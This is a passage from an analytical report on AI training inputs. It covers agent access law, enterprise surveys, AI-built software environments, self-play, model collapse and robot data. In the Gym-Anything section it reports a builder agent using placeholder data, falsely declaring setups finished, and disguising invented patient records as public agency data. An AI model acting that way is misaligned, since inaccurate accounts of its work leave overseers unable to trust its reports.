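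The appeals court thought Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that Perplexity's shopping agent had broken computer hacking law (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The ruling concerned only a temporary ban, and the lawsuit was still going in August.

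If other courts follow this reasoning, companies will find it harder to use hacking law to stop their customers' agents from seeing what the customers themselves can see. An agent would have easier access to one shopper's pages while working for that shopper, but developers would gain no right to train on Amazon's records of what millions of people bought and returned.

### Data or model ability?

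Surveys disagree about whether data or the models themselves limit more business deployments, and many come from companies with something to sell. In a poll for Box's *Context* (2026), 96 per cent of organisations said it was important for agents to reach company content, but only 36 per cent of those using or trying agents had connected them to that content across many uses. The Harris Poll conducted the survey among 1,640 IT decision-makers in four countries, according to THE Journal's *Content Infrastructure, Governance Lag Behind Agentic AI Adoption* (2026).

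Security and privacy was the most common barrier in the Box survey, at 38 per cent, followed by regulation at 29, data spread across systems at 25 and trouble integrating AI with existing systems at 24. Box, which sells document management software, argues that disorganised content is the bigger problem because the five categories related to it together got more mentions than security and regulation. But five categories will usually collect more mentions than two. The question also covered only access to content, so it cannot show how data problems compare with weak models.

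Other surveys allow a rough comparison. Anthropic surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in the United States, of whom 46 per cent cited integration with existing systems as a barrier, 43 per cent cited cost, and 42 per cent cited data access and quality. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026 Report*, reliability came first at 43 per cent, followed by security and privacy at 42 per cent. In the survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, 38 per cent of practitioners ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge, and 17 per cent ranked compliance first.

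The last survey covered people who build agents, many of which are already in use. Those teams had found a way to get the data they needed, so naturally they now worry about reliability. Projects that never got the data are missing from the sample. The categories also overlap, because an agent that cannot access the insurer's old archive will give wrong answers, which its users may call unreliability.

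European firms cite a lack of expertise more often than problems with data as a reason for not using AI. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports Eurostat's 2025 data on companies with more than 250 staff. About 7 per cent gave data availability or quality as a reason, 9 per cent data protection and 10 per cent a lack of expertise. The shares are low because they count all companies, including those that already use AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), covers only EU firms that considered AI and did not adopt it. Of these, 53 per cent cited data protection and 54 per cent unclear legal consequences, but 70 per cent said they lacked people with the right expertise.

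## Environments built by AI systems

A developer that cannot get a firm's records can still build an environment for a model to practise in. If AI agents could do all of that work, developers could fix a shortage of environments by buying more compute, and Davidson's compute thresholds would account for one more of the missing inputs.

### Turning 200 programs into environments

Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything*, tried this with ordinary desktop, web and phone software. To find the programs that matter most to the economy, they gave each of 894 US occupations a share of GDP based on its employment and wages. A language model then listed the software each occupation uses and estimated how much of the work happens in each program. Each occupation contributes to a program's weight as follows:

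contribution = occupation's GDP × share of work done on computers × software category's share of that work × program's share of its category

Suppose accountants produce $100 billion, do 80 per cent of their work on computers, spend half of that time in spreadsheets, and use Excel for 90 per cent of their spreadsheet work. Then $36 billion of what they produce would be attributed to Excel. Aggarwal and colleagues warn against using their estimates to rank software.

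For each of 200 programs, a "creation agent" running on Claude Opus wrote scripts to install the program, fill it with realistic data and set up a starting point. It looked for public medical scans to use in radiology software, for example. The agent also had to launch the program and save screenshots and logs as evidence that everything worked.

The evidence was necessary because the builder agent's reports were unreliable. It sometimes used placeholder data, or declared the job finished when the program was still on its setup screen. A second agent therefore checked the evidence and the scripts against a list of requirements and sent back a list of faults. In a trial on ten programs, an auditor running on a different model from the builder found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than one running on the same model. In one laboratory system, the same-model auditor accepted the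 patient data as realistic, but the other auditor read the script and found that the builder had written the records directly into it, under comments crediting them to public health agencies.

A strong agent then wrote five seed tasks per program and tried them out in the software. In a cheaper process, Gemini 3 Pro used the seeds as examples to write 75 more without opening the program. Another model compared each task's opening screen with its instructions. With seeds, 88.9 per cent of tasks passed, compared with 55.2 per cent without. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained.

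To test whether the tasks were useful for training, Aggarwal and colleagues collected about 2,000 successful attempts by a larger model, Kimi-K2.5, and trained a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate them. Its pass rate on separate test tasks rose from 1.6 to 4.4 per cent, slightly above that of a model twice its size without this training. Its average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 12.7 to 22.5 out of 100. Each doubling of the training data added about 3.5 points to the average score.

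Each program also has one very long task, which often needs more than 200 steps. GPT-5.4, the best model at publication in April 2026, fully completed 27.5 per cent of these tasks, at about $18 an attempt. With a $5 limit, it completed 3 per cent.

Newer models do much better. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, report that GPT-6 Astra scored above 90 per cent on tasks from this collection in September. That score includes partial credit, so the comparable figure is GPT-5.4's average of 55.5, though the comparison is loose because the newer test used fewer tasks. They conclude that the field needs harder tasks.

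### Software the agents could not install

Aggarwal and colleagues' catalogue listed about 16,600 programs, of which about 3,400 passed their filters. A program had to be free, have a graphical interface, and run in isolation on Windows, Linux or Android. The check for access barriers alone ruled out 8,591 programs: 4,651 needed an account from an organisation, 3,279 needed a personal online account, and about 661 needed special hardware.

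The compute budget limited the work to 200 programs, so more compute would produce more environments, up to a point. Covering all 3,400 programs would take 17 times the budget if each needed the same amount of compute. The other 13,200 would still need a licence, a login or a machine.

The excluded programs include some of the most important ones. Epic, which hospitals use for patient records, requires a hospital's credentials, and the Bloomberg Terminal requires a paid licence. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced such programs with the closest ones they could run. They made about 429 substitutions while drawing up a longer list of about 488 products, which suggests that they could not run much of the most economically important software.

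It is not yet known whether practice on a free program prepares a model to use its commercial rival. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the small model on a quarter or half of the 200 programs, it got 65 to 87 per cent of the full gain on those programs, but only 22 to 27 per cent on the rest. Free substitutes could be more useful than these figures imply, because a free spreadsheet resembles Excel more than it resembles a randomly chosen program, and larger models may generalise better.

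CUA-Gym, by Wang and colleagues, avoids many licensing problems by imitating software products. One agent researches a product on the web, studies screenshots of it, and writes a specification. A second agent builds a web version, and a third clicks every control and reports differences from the specification until none remain. The project includes 94 of these imitations and 16 desktop programs.

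The imitations leave out logins, connections to other companies' services, network delays and rare server failures. For the insurer whose burst-pipe claim is spread over four systems, getting those systems to work together is a large part of the job. An agent also needs public documentation to imitate a program, and a company's in-house software usually has none.

### Filtering out broken tasks

The builders also need some evidence that each task is possible. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a third pipeline, which makes tasks that a model solves by typing commands. The three projects check their tasks differently.

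| | Gym-Anything | CUA-Gym | Endless Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice setting | 200 real programs | 94 imitation web applications, 16 desktop programs | Isolated command-line systems |
| Grader | A model with a checklist and hidden answers | A program written by a second agent | Tests written by a model from hidden answers |
| Evidence that a task is solvable | The opening screen matches the instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts it | OpenAI's o3 solves it at least once in 16 attempts |
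| Tasks kept | 12,103 | 32,112 | 3,255 |

Gym-Anything's check is the weakest, because a task can open on a sensible screen and still be impossible to finish. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), three models scored between 45.6 and 47.3 on 1,295 of Gym-Anything's test tasks. Broken tasks may be one reason for these scores, but the limit of 150 steps per attempt could also explain them.

In Endless Terminals, a model writes a task together with hidden details of the correct result, then builds the system where the task takes place. If the starting files are wrong, it gets up to three rounds to fix the system. It also writes tests for the finished work, and these must fail before any work is done. Finally, o3 attempts each task 16 times, and this step removes about half of the candidate tasks.

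CUA-Gym's agents had up to five rounds to produce a grader that gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one. A vote among several language models then removed about 3,100 tasks with faults such as unclear instructions. Another 1,278 were removed because Claude could not solve them or found them trivial. A separate model judged the final screen in Claude's attempts, and if its verdict differed too much from the grader's, the grader was sent back for repair.

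Like Reflection's rule, these filters also remove some hard but sound tasks. If o3 solves a task 2 per cent of the time, the task has a 28 per cent chance of being solved at least once in 16 attempts and so surviving. At 0.1 per cent, the chance is 1.6 per cent. o3 succeeded on every attempt at about half of the surviving tasks, so a model as strong as o3 would learn nothing from that half under GRPO, which needs both passes and failures on a task.

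Training on the surviving tasks still helped much weaker models. One with 7 billion parameters improved from 10.7 to 53.3 per cent on new tasks from the same pipeline. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks were written by people, it improved only from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent, and the best model Gandhi and colleagues trained reached 6.7 per cent. They cite 42.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it had more turns and better supporting software.

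Developers can raise the ceiling by repeating the filter with a stronger model. They can also choose tasks to suit the model in training. Apple's researchers did this in *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) by favouring tasks that the model solved in about half of eight attempts.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Master*, extended the range of solvable tasks by putting more effort into each one. Their agents break known tasks into small operations and combine these into longer tasks. When an attempt fails, software restores the computer to a point before the mistake, and the model continues with a hint about what went wrong. This raised the success rate from 14.6 to 49.8 per cent on tasks combining 40 operations in three programs, and from zero to 18.7 per cent on tasks combining 50 operations in eight programs.

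In this way, compute can be used to produce verified tasks that a model could not solve in a single attempt. The method suits tasks made up of many familiar steps. If one step needs an idea the model never comes up with, retrying will not help, and a person or a stronger model has to show that the task is possible.

### More tasks or more kinds of software

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the number of training tasks by training the same model with reinforcement learning on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest peak score on OSWorld-Verified and showed no sign of levelling off. The other two levelled off closer to the starting score of about 53 per cent.

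Wang and colleagues then varied the number of environments in an experiment that took less compute, training the model to imitate Claude's successful attempts. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of 10 helped a little. Doubling the attempts to 6,000 across the same 80 environments helped much more. They conclude that more attempts cannot replace a variety of environments, but they did not test this directly by trying 6,000 attempts in 10 environments.

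Gandhi and colleagues also credit their gains to the scale of their environments. Their main results compare trained models with untrained ones and with models trained by other methods, so they do not show how much each extra task adds.

### Gradual gains or a sudden jump

An agent that builds good environments could help train a better agent, which would build better environments. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts that such a loop is possible but expects its effect to grow gradually, because AI systems can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build good ones alone. The researcher also thinks the existing trend in AI progress already reflects better environments, because companies have kept improving them and progress would have been slower otherwise.

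The opposing view is that companies have trained on poor environments because good ones were hard to get, and that progress will jump once AI can make good ones in bulk. One commenter on the post expected newer coding models to sharply increase the number and quality of environments. Another doubted that companies had already exploited every opportunity, since they have too few people and too few chances to test ideas.

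A third commenter suggested that for each software project, some particular model is the first to be reliable enough to be useful. If the same holds for building environments, each program could have a sharp threshold while the overall trend stays smooth, because different programs would cross their thresholds at different times.

The Redwood researcher guessed in the post that AI might need about three years to build new kinds of high-quality environment mostly alone, which seems to have been too cautious. Less than a year later, Aggarwal and colleagues' agents had built 200 environments, with people writing the general instructions and checking that each program launched. It is debatable whether these count as high-quality, because nobody confirmed that every task was solvable.

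The best direct test of the loop suggests that gains are gradual. Yu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model in three rounds, with 63,000 new tasks in the first, 38,000 in the second and 14,000 in the third. After each round they checked where the model failed and collected more tasks of that kind. With a final stage of reinforcement learning, its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 54.6 to 80.2.

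But the loop depended on people's tutorial videos for its original tasks and on a separate model to turn the videos into training data. When the model in training converted the videos itself, the gains were limited, and stronger models brought larger gains. A company at the frontier may have no stronger model to use, but its own model would make fewer mistakes than one with 27 billion parameters, so its loop might work better than the one Yu and colleagues tested.

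Scores on the *OSWorld2.0* benchmark have risen a lot in a few months, but they do not show how much of the rise came from environments that AI systems built. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced 108 computer workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 completed about 13 per cent of them at publication in June. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.33 per cent.

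### Invented exceptions, standards and outcomes

In most of these tasks, the correct answer depends on data that an agent wrote into the setup. One Gym-Anything task asks how many minutes a drone operator flew in October 2023. The answer is 135, because the setup contains one flight of 45 minutes and one of 90.

An agent could make a similar task based on the wholesaler's problem. It could invent a supplier who charges 2 per cent over the order price and put the director's agreement to the higher price in an old email. Practising on such cases might teach a model to look for an agreement before disputing a charge, which would be useful at any wholesaler. But the model would not learn what this director agreed by telephone. The agent can also include only the exceptions it thinks of, and it is least likely to think of the unusual ones that take up the two employees' time.

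The pipeline also sets some of the standards for good work. In another Gym-Anything task, a model mistyped a figure in a statistics program, which then displayed the wrong result. The model reported the mathematically correct answer, but the grader gave it zero because the program had never displayed that number. An auditor who needs to trace every figure would probably agree with the grader, but a manager who only wanted the right answer might not, so the employer has to decide which standard applies.

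Some tasks do use true outcomes that somebody has already measured and published. In one, the model estimates the size of a planet from real telescope images of its star, and astronomers already know the answer. Nobody has published the lender's defaults in this way. An agent could invent 10,000 borrowers in an afternoon, but it would also have to invent the rule for who fails to repay, so a model trained on them would learn the agent's assumptions about which restaurants default.

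Pipelines could train a model to seek out information it lacks. *OSWorld2.0* reports that agents often guess instead of asking the user, and struggle most on tasks that depend on hidden information they must recover. A builder could add a simulated colleague who answers questions and reward the model for asking good ones.

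## Simulation, self-play and the shortage of robot data

The rules of chess determine who wins, so a program can play against itself and learn from reliable results as soon as each game ends. Researchers call this self-play. A developer can run as many games as they can afford, which comes close to turning compute directly into training data.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave the best-known demonstration in December 2017 with AlphaZero, a program that started with the rules of chess, shogi or Go and no records of human games. AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move (*p*) and a forecast of the result (*v*), from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play, which gives it better move probabilities (*π*) than the network produced at first. At the end of the game, the rules supply the true result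 (*z*). Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

The squared term pulls the forecast towards the actual result. The other term trains the network to pick immediately the moves that the program found by searching. The improved network then plays both sides in the next games, so the opponent gets stronger too. An equal opponent also keeps the difficulty right, because the program wins about half of the games that aren't drawn. Beliaev had to adjust his mathematics problems during training to keep the pass rate near half.

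AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using about 5,000 specialised processors. It then won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Critics objected to Stockfish's settings, but AlphaZero also won a longer match, published in 2018, under fairer conditions.

Chess has complete rules, costs almost nothing to restart and has a clear winner. Most work lacks at least one of these.

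| Task | Known rules | Cheap resets | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Complete | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiation | The other side's behaviour has no rules | Yes between two models, no with real customers | Rarely, since both sides can gain |
| Surgery | Simulators only approximate living tissue | No | Results may take months |
| Warehouse packing | Simulators approximate the physics well for rigid items | Yes in simulation, otherwise someone unpacks the box | Mostly: the items are in and the lid shuts |

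A model that learns to negotiate only with copies of itself learns to deal with those copies. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues used self-play to train an agent for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances. It did poorly among players who followed human conventions, because it had developed its own. Packing comes closest to chess. A second model could act as the opponent by choosing awkward combinations of items, as long as a simulator could check whether they fit.

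### Models that set their own problems

Language models can play a similar game with one model in both roles. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model write short problems about computer programs and then solve them. For example, the model writes a program and an input, and the solver has to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer. The solver earns a reward for each right answer, while the problem-setter earns

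1 − *s*

where *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, or nothing if every attempt fails. A problem that the solver gets right one time in eight earns the setter 0.875, and a trivial or impossible problem earns zero. The setter therefore learns to write problems that the solver can only just manage.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average across several mathematics tests, although they had practised only on programs. They had already learned from a great deal of human text, whereas AlphaZero started from nothing. The larger limit is that the method relies on running programs to check answers, much as AlphaZero relied on the rules of chess to determine who had won. A model could generate any number of insurance claims, but no program could determine which of them an insurer ought to pay.

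Google's SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games, learns without exact answers to check its attempts against. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a loop in which Gemini, Google's general model, proposes a task and estimates how well the agent did. The agent then trains on its own attempts. Without new human demonstrations, it improved at tasks it had previously failed. But Gemini, like other models used as judges, can reward failures, and the agent was trained in video games, which can be restarted freely.

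### Training on a model's own output

These methods train a model on its own output, which can make the model worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write the training data for the next model, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

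When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare features disappear first. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 has some odd feature, and each model learns from 1,000 invoices that the previous model wrote and reproduces the frequencies in that sample exactly. The chance that the first batch contains no odd invoice is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and in that case no later model will write one. By the tenth batch, the chance that the feature has disappeared is about 84 per cent.

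Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't throw away their real data. They worked out what happens in linear regression, a simple statistical method. If each generation's synthetic data replace the previous data, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the synthetic data join a growing pile that still includes the real data, the error after *n* generations is at most

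1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the error from real data alone. This sum never exceeds 1.65. Small language models behaved in much the same way. In the invoice example, the odd feature can't die out, because the original records still contain it.

Developers now also check synthetic examples before using them. Zhao and colleagues could discard wrong answers because they ran every program, and the pipelines for synthetic office tasks filter their output too. Each check adds information the model did not have, whereas Shumailov and colleagues deliberately added none. Collapse is therefore a real risk when training is careless, but it is unlikely to hold back a developer with real data and a good grader. Where both are scarce, as in robotics, synthetic data are harder to use safely.

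### Hours of robot data

Robots learn from recordings of movement, which few people had reason to make until recently. Robotics has no public stock of data comparable to the text available for training language models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion, and the largest models now use tens of trillions.

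Reading time gives a rough way to compare the two. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, so it would take 15 million hours to read GPT-3's training text and 15 billion to read the whole stock. The start-up Generalist has one of the largest data collections for robots. Its *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, reports over half a million hours of people handling objects, about a thirtieth of the time needed to read GPT-3's training text. An hour of video contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, but successive frames are nearly identical, and nobody knows how many hours of reading an hour of video is equivalent to.

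Generalist declared that "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data" in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, when it had 270,000 hours of data. It then nearly doubled its collection within five months, which suggests that more data were still worth paying for.

### Remote operation, human video and simulation

In teleoperation, a person remotely steers a robot through a task while software records the camera images and the robot's movements. The recordings match the robot's body exactly. Potter points out that the method needs a robot and an operator for every hour recorded, that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and that only a fraction of the data seems to be useful.

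To record human video, people wear cameras and sometimes motion sensors while they work with their own hands. They move naturally and quickly, but a robot has different hands, and video does not show how hard a person grips.

A simulator computes what would happen if a robot moved in a certain way. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once and reset them instantly, but the physics is only approximate.

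*Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, an online article, puts a teleoperation station at $40,000 to $60,000 and the parts for a wearable recording rig at about $600. The table converts these prices to hourly costs, assuming that each station or rig lasts 6,000 hours and that labor costs $20 an hour. The simulation figure is the cost of renting computers to run a simple picking task.

| Source | Equipment per hour | Total per hour | Main gap from reality |
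|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $8 | $28 | Slow, clumsy movements and little sense of touch |
| Human video, paid recorder | $0.10 | $20 | Different hands, and forces are missing |
| Human video, someone already at work | $0.10 | $0.10 plus any payment for consent | The same |
| Simulation | $2 | $2 plus the cost of building it | Approximate physics and appearance |

Once wages are included, paying someone to record with a wearable rig costs only about 30 per cent less than paying a teleoperator. The larger savings come from recording people who are already doing the work, or from getting more useful data out of each hour. If only a third of teleoperated recordings are usable, each usable hour costs about $85. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that HumanEgo learned four tasks from 30 minutes of human video per task, with an average success rate of 92.5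 per cent. It beat training on teleoperation data collected over the same time by 41 per cent.

### The gap between simulation and reality

Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the sim-to-real gap as the difference between two functions. Given a state *x* and an action *u*, the simulator computes the next state as *f*sim(*x*, *u*, *e*), where *e* is settings such as mass and friction. The real next state is *f*real(*x*, *u*), and the two never match exactly.

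Suppose a robot lifts a 5-kilogram carton between its palms. Each palm has to press with a force of at least

*F* = *mg* / 2*μ*

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *μ* measures how well the palms grip the carton. If the simulator uses a *μ* of 0.5, the robot learns that 49 newtons is enough. If the real cartons have a slippery film with a *μ* of 0.25, they need 98 newtons and the robot drops them.

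The usual remedy is domain randomisation, changing the simulator's settings between attempts. If *μ* varies from 0.2 to 0.6, a robot that can't detect slipping will learn to press with 123 newtons every time, which will hold any carton in that range but may crush the weak ones. A robot with touch sensors can learn to press harder when a carton starts to slide. Neither robot will have practised with a *μ* of 0.1. The essay *Moravec’s paradox* argues more generally that randomisation makes a robot robust to changes but doesn't teach it to learn on the fly.

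Simulation has worked best for walking. The roboticist Kyle Morgenstein describes four-legged robots that learned to walk entirely in simulation and then walked in the real world. Walking mostly involves hard feet on firm ground, which is easier to model than fingers on cloth. Someone also has to build the simulator, and *From Simulation to Reality*, a thesis on tools for robot learning, treats an accurate model of the robot's own hardware as a precondition for useful training.

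Developers can also have a robot practise in a simulation of the particular room where it will work. MIT researchers did this with a system called RialTo, which did 67 per cent better than imitation learning, according to The Robot Report's *MIT CSAIL teaches robots to do chores using Real-to-Sim-to-Real* (2024).

### What more hours of video achieve

Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, measured how much a robot benefits from training on human video. They trained models on between 1,000 and 20,000 hours of video from head-mounted cameras in homes, shops and workshops, and used software to estimate the position of each hand. They then trained each model on a small number of teleoperated demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as drawing liquid into a syringe. The average task score, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

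The error in predicting people's hand movements followed a formula:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(*D*)

Each doubling of the video removes about 0.002 from the error. The paper defines *D* as hours of video, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, so *D* is presumably in thousands of hours. Even then, the straight line would reach zero error at about 3 million hours, only six times the size of Generalist's collection, so it must bend eventually. Zheng and colleagues do not extrapolate beyond their data. *Motus2* (2026) found the same kind of trend between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of video from paired cameras.

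The robot still needed some data of its own. Zheng and colleagues added a middle stage with 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from robots, doing similar tasks in matching scenes. After that, with one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, the robot folded a shirt with 88 per cent success. Models that skipped either the large video stage or the matched stage failed. The type of human data also mattered in *λ0* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that walk and carry things. Leaving out recordings of whole-body movement reduced success by 40 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for leaving out the hand footage.

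Commercial results support this. Generalist trained GEN-1 on its wearable recordings without any robot data, then gave it about one hour of robot data per task. GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64 per cent, and a version trained without the human recordings averaged 19 per cent. GEN-1 was also trained with better methods, so data explain only part of its improvement on the previous model. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks fall short of 99 per cent and that others would need a higher rate to be useful. In its longest run without a failure, GEN-1 packed about 100 phones, which by the 3/*n* rule is consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 per cent.

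Ordinary internet video would be far more plentiful than footage from special cameras, but what makes it useful to a robot is an open question, according to Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) in *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*

High precision may be the most expensive requirement. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including inserting a peg, and found that the number of demonstrations *N* rises with the required precision as

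log *N* = *a* + *b* / (*P* − *c*)

where *P* is the permitted error and *a*, *b* and *c* depend on the task. Data needs explode as *P* approaches *c*. Suppose that tightening the tolerance from 4 millimetres above *c* to 2 takes ten times as many demonstrations. Going from 2 to 1 then takes a hundred times as many again, and going from 1 to a half takes ten thousand times as many. On this formula no quantity of demonstrations gets below *c*. A better camera or a different gripper might, by changing the task's constants.

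### Gemini Robotics 2.5

Google DeepMind's latest robot model combines these sources. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced it on 10 November as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares its success rates on several tasks with those of an earlier model.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
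|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The scores of zero may make progress look more sudden than it was. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the version released in July scored 32 per cent on a dustpan task, though the two tests may have differed. Soft materials are still difficult for the new model.

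Google DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to reduce the need for real recordings. Argon builds a realistic simulation of a scene from images of it, then generates thousands of variations for robots to practice in. Developers combine these with real demonstrations. Argon also analyzes videos of failed attempts and suggests causes, and the developers test fixes in simulation and on real robots. The published success rates cover all the improvements together, so simulation's contribution can't be separated out.

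The company also tested the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets and placed them in the right containers. According to 智东西, the head of Apptronik, which makes the robots, said their performance dropped only slightly when they moved to the real line, after a few weeks of additional training.

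That is encouraging evidence about the gap between practice and reality, but 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials. If the 96 per cent came from 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to over 99 per cent, whereas 1,000 attempts would narrow the range to roughly 95 to 97 per cent. At 96 per cent, a robot that picks 1,000 brackets a day would make about 40 mistakes.

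### Vedder and Sutton on simulated practice

Researchers disagree about what will remove the remaining mistakes. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with developers first training a model to imitate a huge number of recordings, then improving it with reinforcement learning. He argues that imitation alone won't be reliable enough, and that people can't correct a model by hand for every new task. He is confident that the solution is to build conventional physics simulations from real scenes, train the model in them and then return to the real robot.

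Speed is a strong reason to prefer simulation. Reflection's language model made 100 million attempts in its final training run. If each attempt took a robot one minute, 100 robots working day and night would need almost two years to make that many. A developer can run as many copies of a simulator as it has processors for.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, takes nearly the opposite view. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so what an agent has learned is an approximation that it must keep updating. In the carton example, a supplier will eventually introduce a film that nobody simulated.

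Both sides appeal to Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods able to exploit more compute eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. Vedder applies it to pretraining and simulated practice. Sutton could reply that engineers build their own knowledge into a simulator, including guesses about which kinds of carton exist.

Still, a simulator can be useful without representing the whole world. A simulator for a packing robot needs accurate cartons but not weather. Vedder's method also begins with recordings of real scenes, so developers could record the new film, update the simulator and retrain the robot. The practical disagreement is over how often they would have to do this, and whether a robot that learned on the job would do better.

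Some early evidence supports learning from real experience. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend* reports that the company's robots improved predictably the longer they practised with reinforcement learning on real hardware. The company sells these robots, and its result doesn't show that simulated practice would have been less effective.

A long trial in changing workplaces could help decide between the two views. Suppose a developer trains a packing robot on recordings and simulation, then stops all training and sends it to warehouses that were not in its training data. If it still packs 99.9 per cent of orders correctly a year later, after the warehouses have changed many of their products, Vedder's case would look very strong. Sutton's case would be stronger if the robot's success rate fell, extra simulated practice failed to restore it, and an identical robot that kept learning from its own mistakes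 continued to improve.

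## Data gathered from products in use

A robot that kept learning in a warehouse would produce new training data as it worked. Some software products already collect data this way. Each time someone uses one, it can record what the model did and how the person reacted, and the developer can train the next version on that record. If the new version attracts more users, they produce more data. Developers call this loop a data flywheel. It could supply several scarce inputs at once, because the user's work serves as the environment and their reaction as the grade.

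Each link in the loop depends on a condition that can fail.

| Link | What it needs | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Use produces a signal | Reactions that reflect the quality of the work | People accept bad work or ignore good work |
| The signal updates the model | Permission to train, and access to the model's parameters | A contract forbids training, or another company owns the model |
| The update improves the product | Lessons that apply to later work | The data are out of date, or fit only one customer |
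| The better product brings more use | Users who respond to quality | Users would have stayed anyway, or leave for other reasons |

The signal depends on what the developer chooses to measure. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, trains its models on millions of logged conversations to make them more engaging. Engagement is a suitable measure for entertainment, but an insurer that rewarded long conversations might train a model to prolong them by leaving customers' questions unanswered.

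Even good data from users may go unused. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) argues that users provide cheaper and potentially more representative feedback than trained annotators, but that a lack of standards limits how much companies use it to fine-tune models. Many business contracts also forbid training on customers' data, and a company that builds its product on another developer's closed model cannot change the model's parameters itself.

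In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright quote the founder of x.ai, whose software arranged meetings by email. He thought Google's huge archive of emails and calendars was no threat because it contained no examples of people replying to a machine. A company could collect those replies only by releasing a product that people found useful before it had learned much from them.

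### How Cursor turns suggestions into rewards

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) explains how the company trains on programmers' responses to these suggestions.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is

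0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

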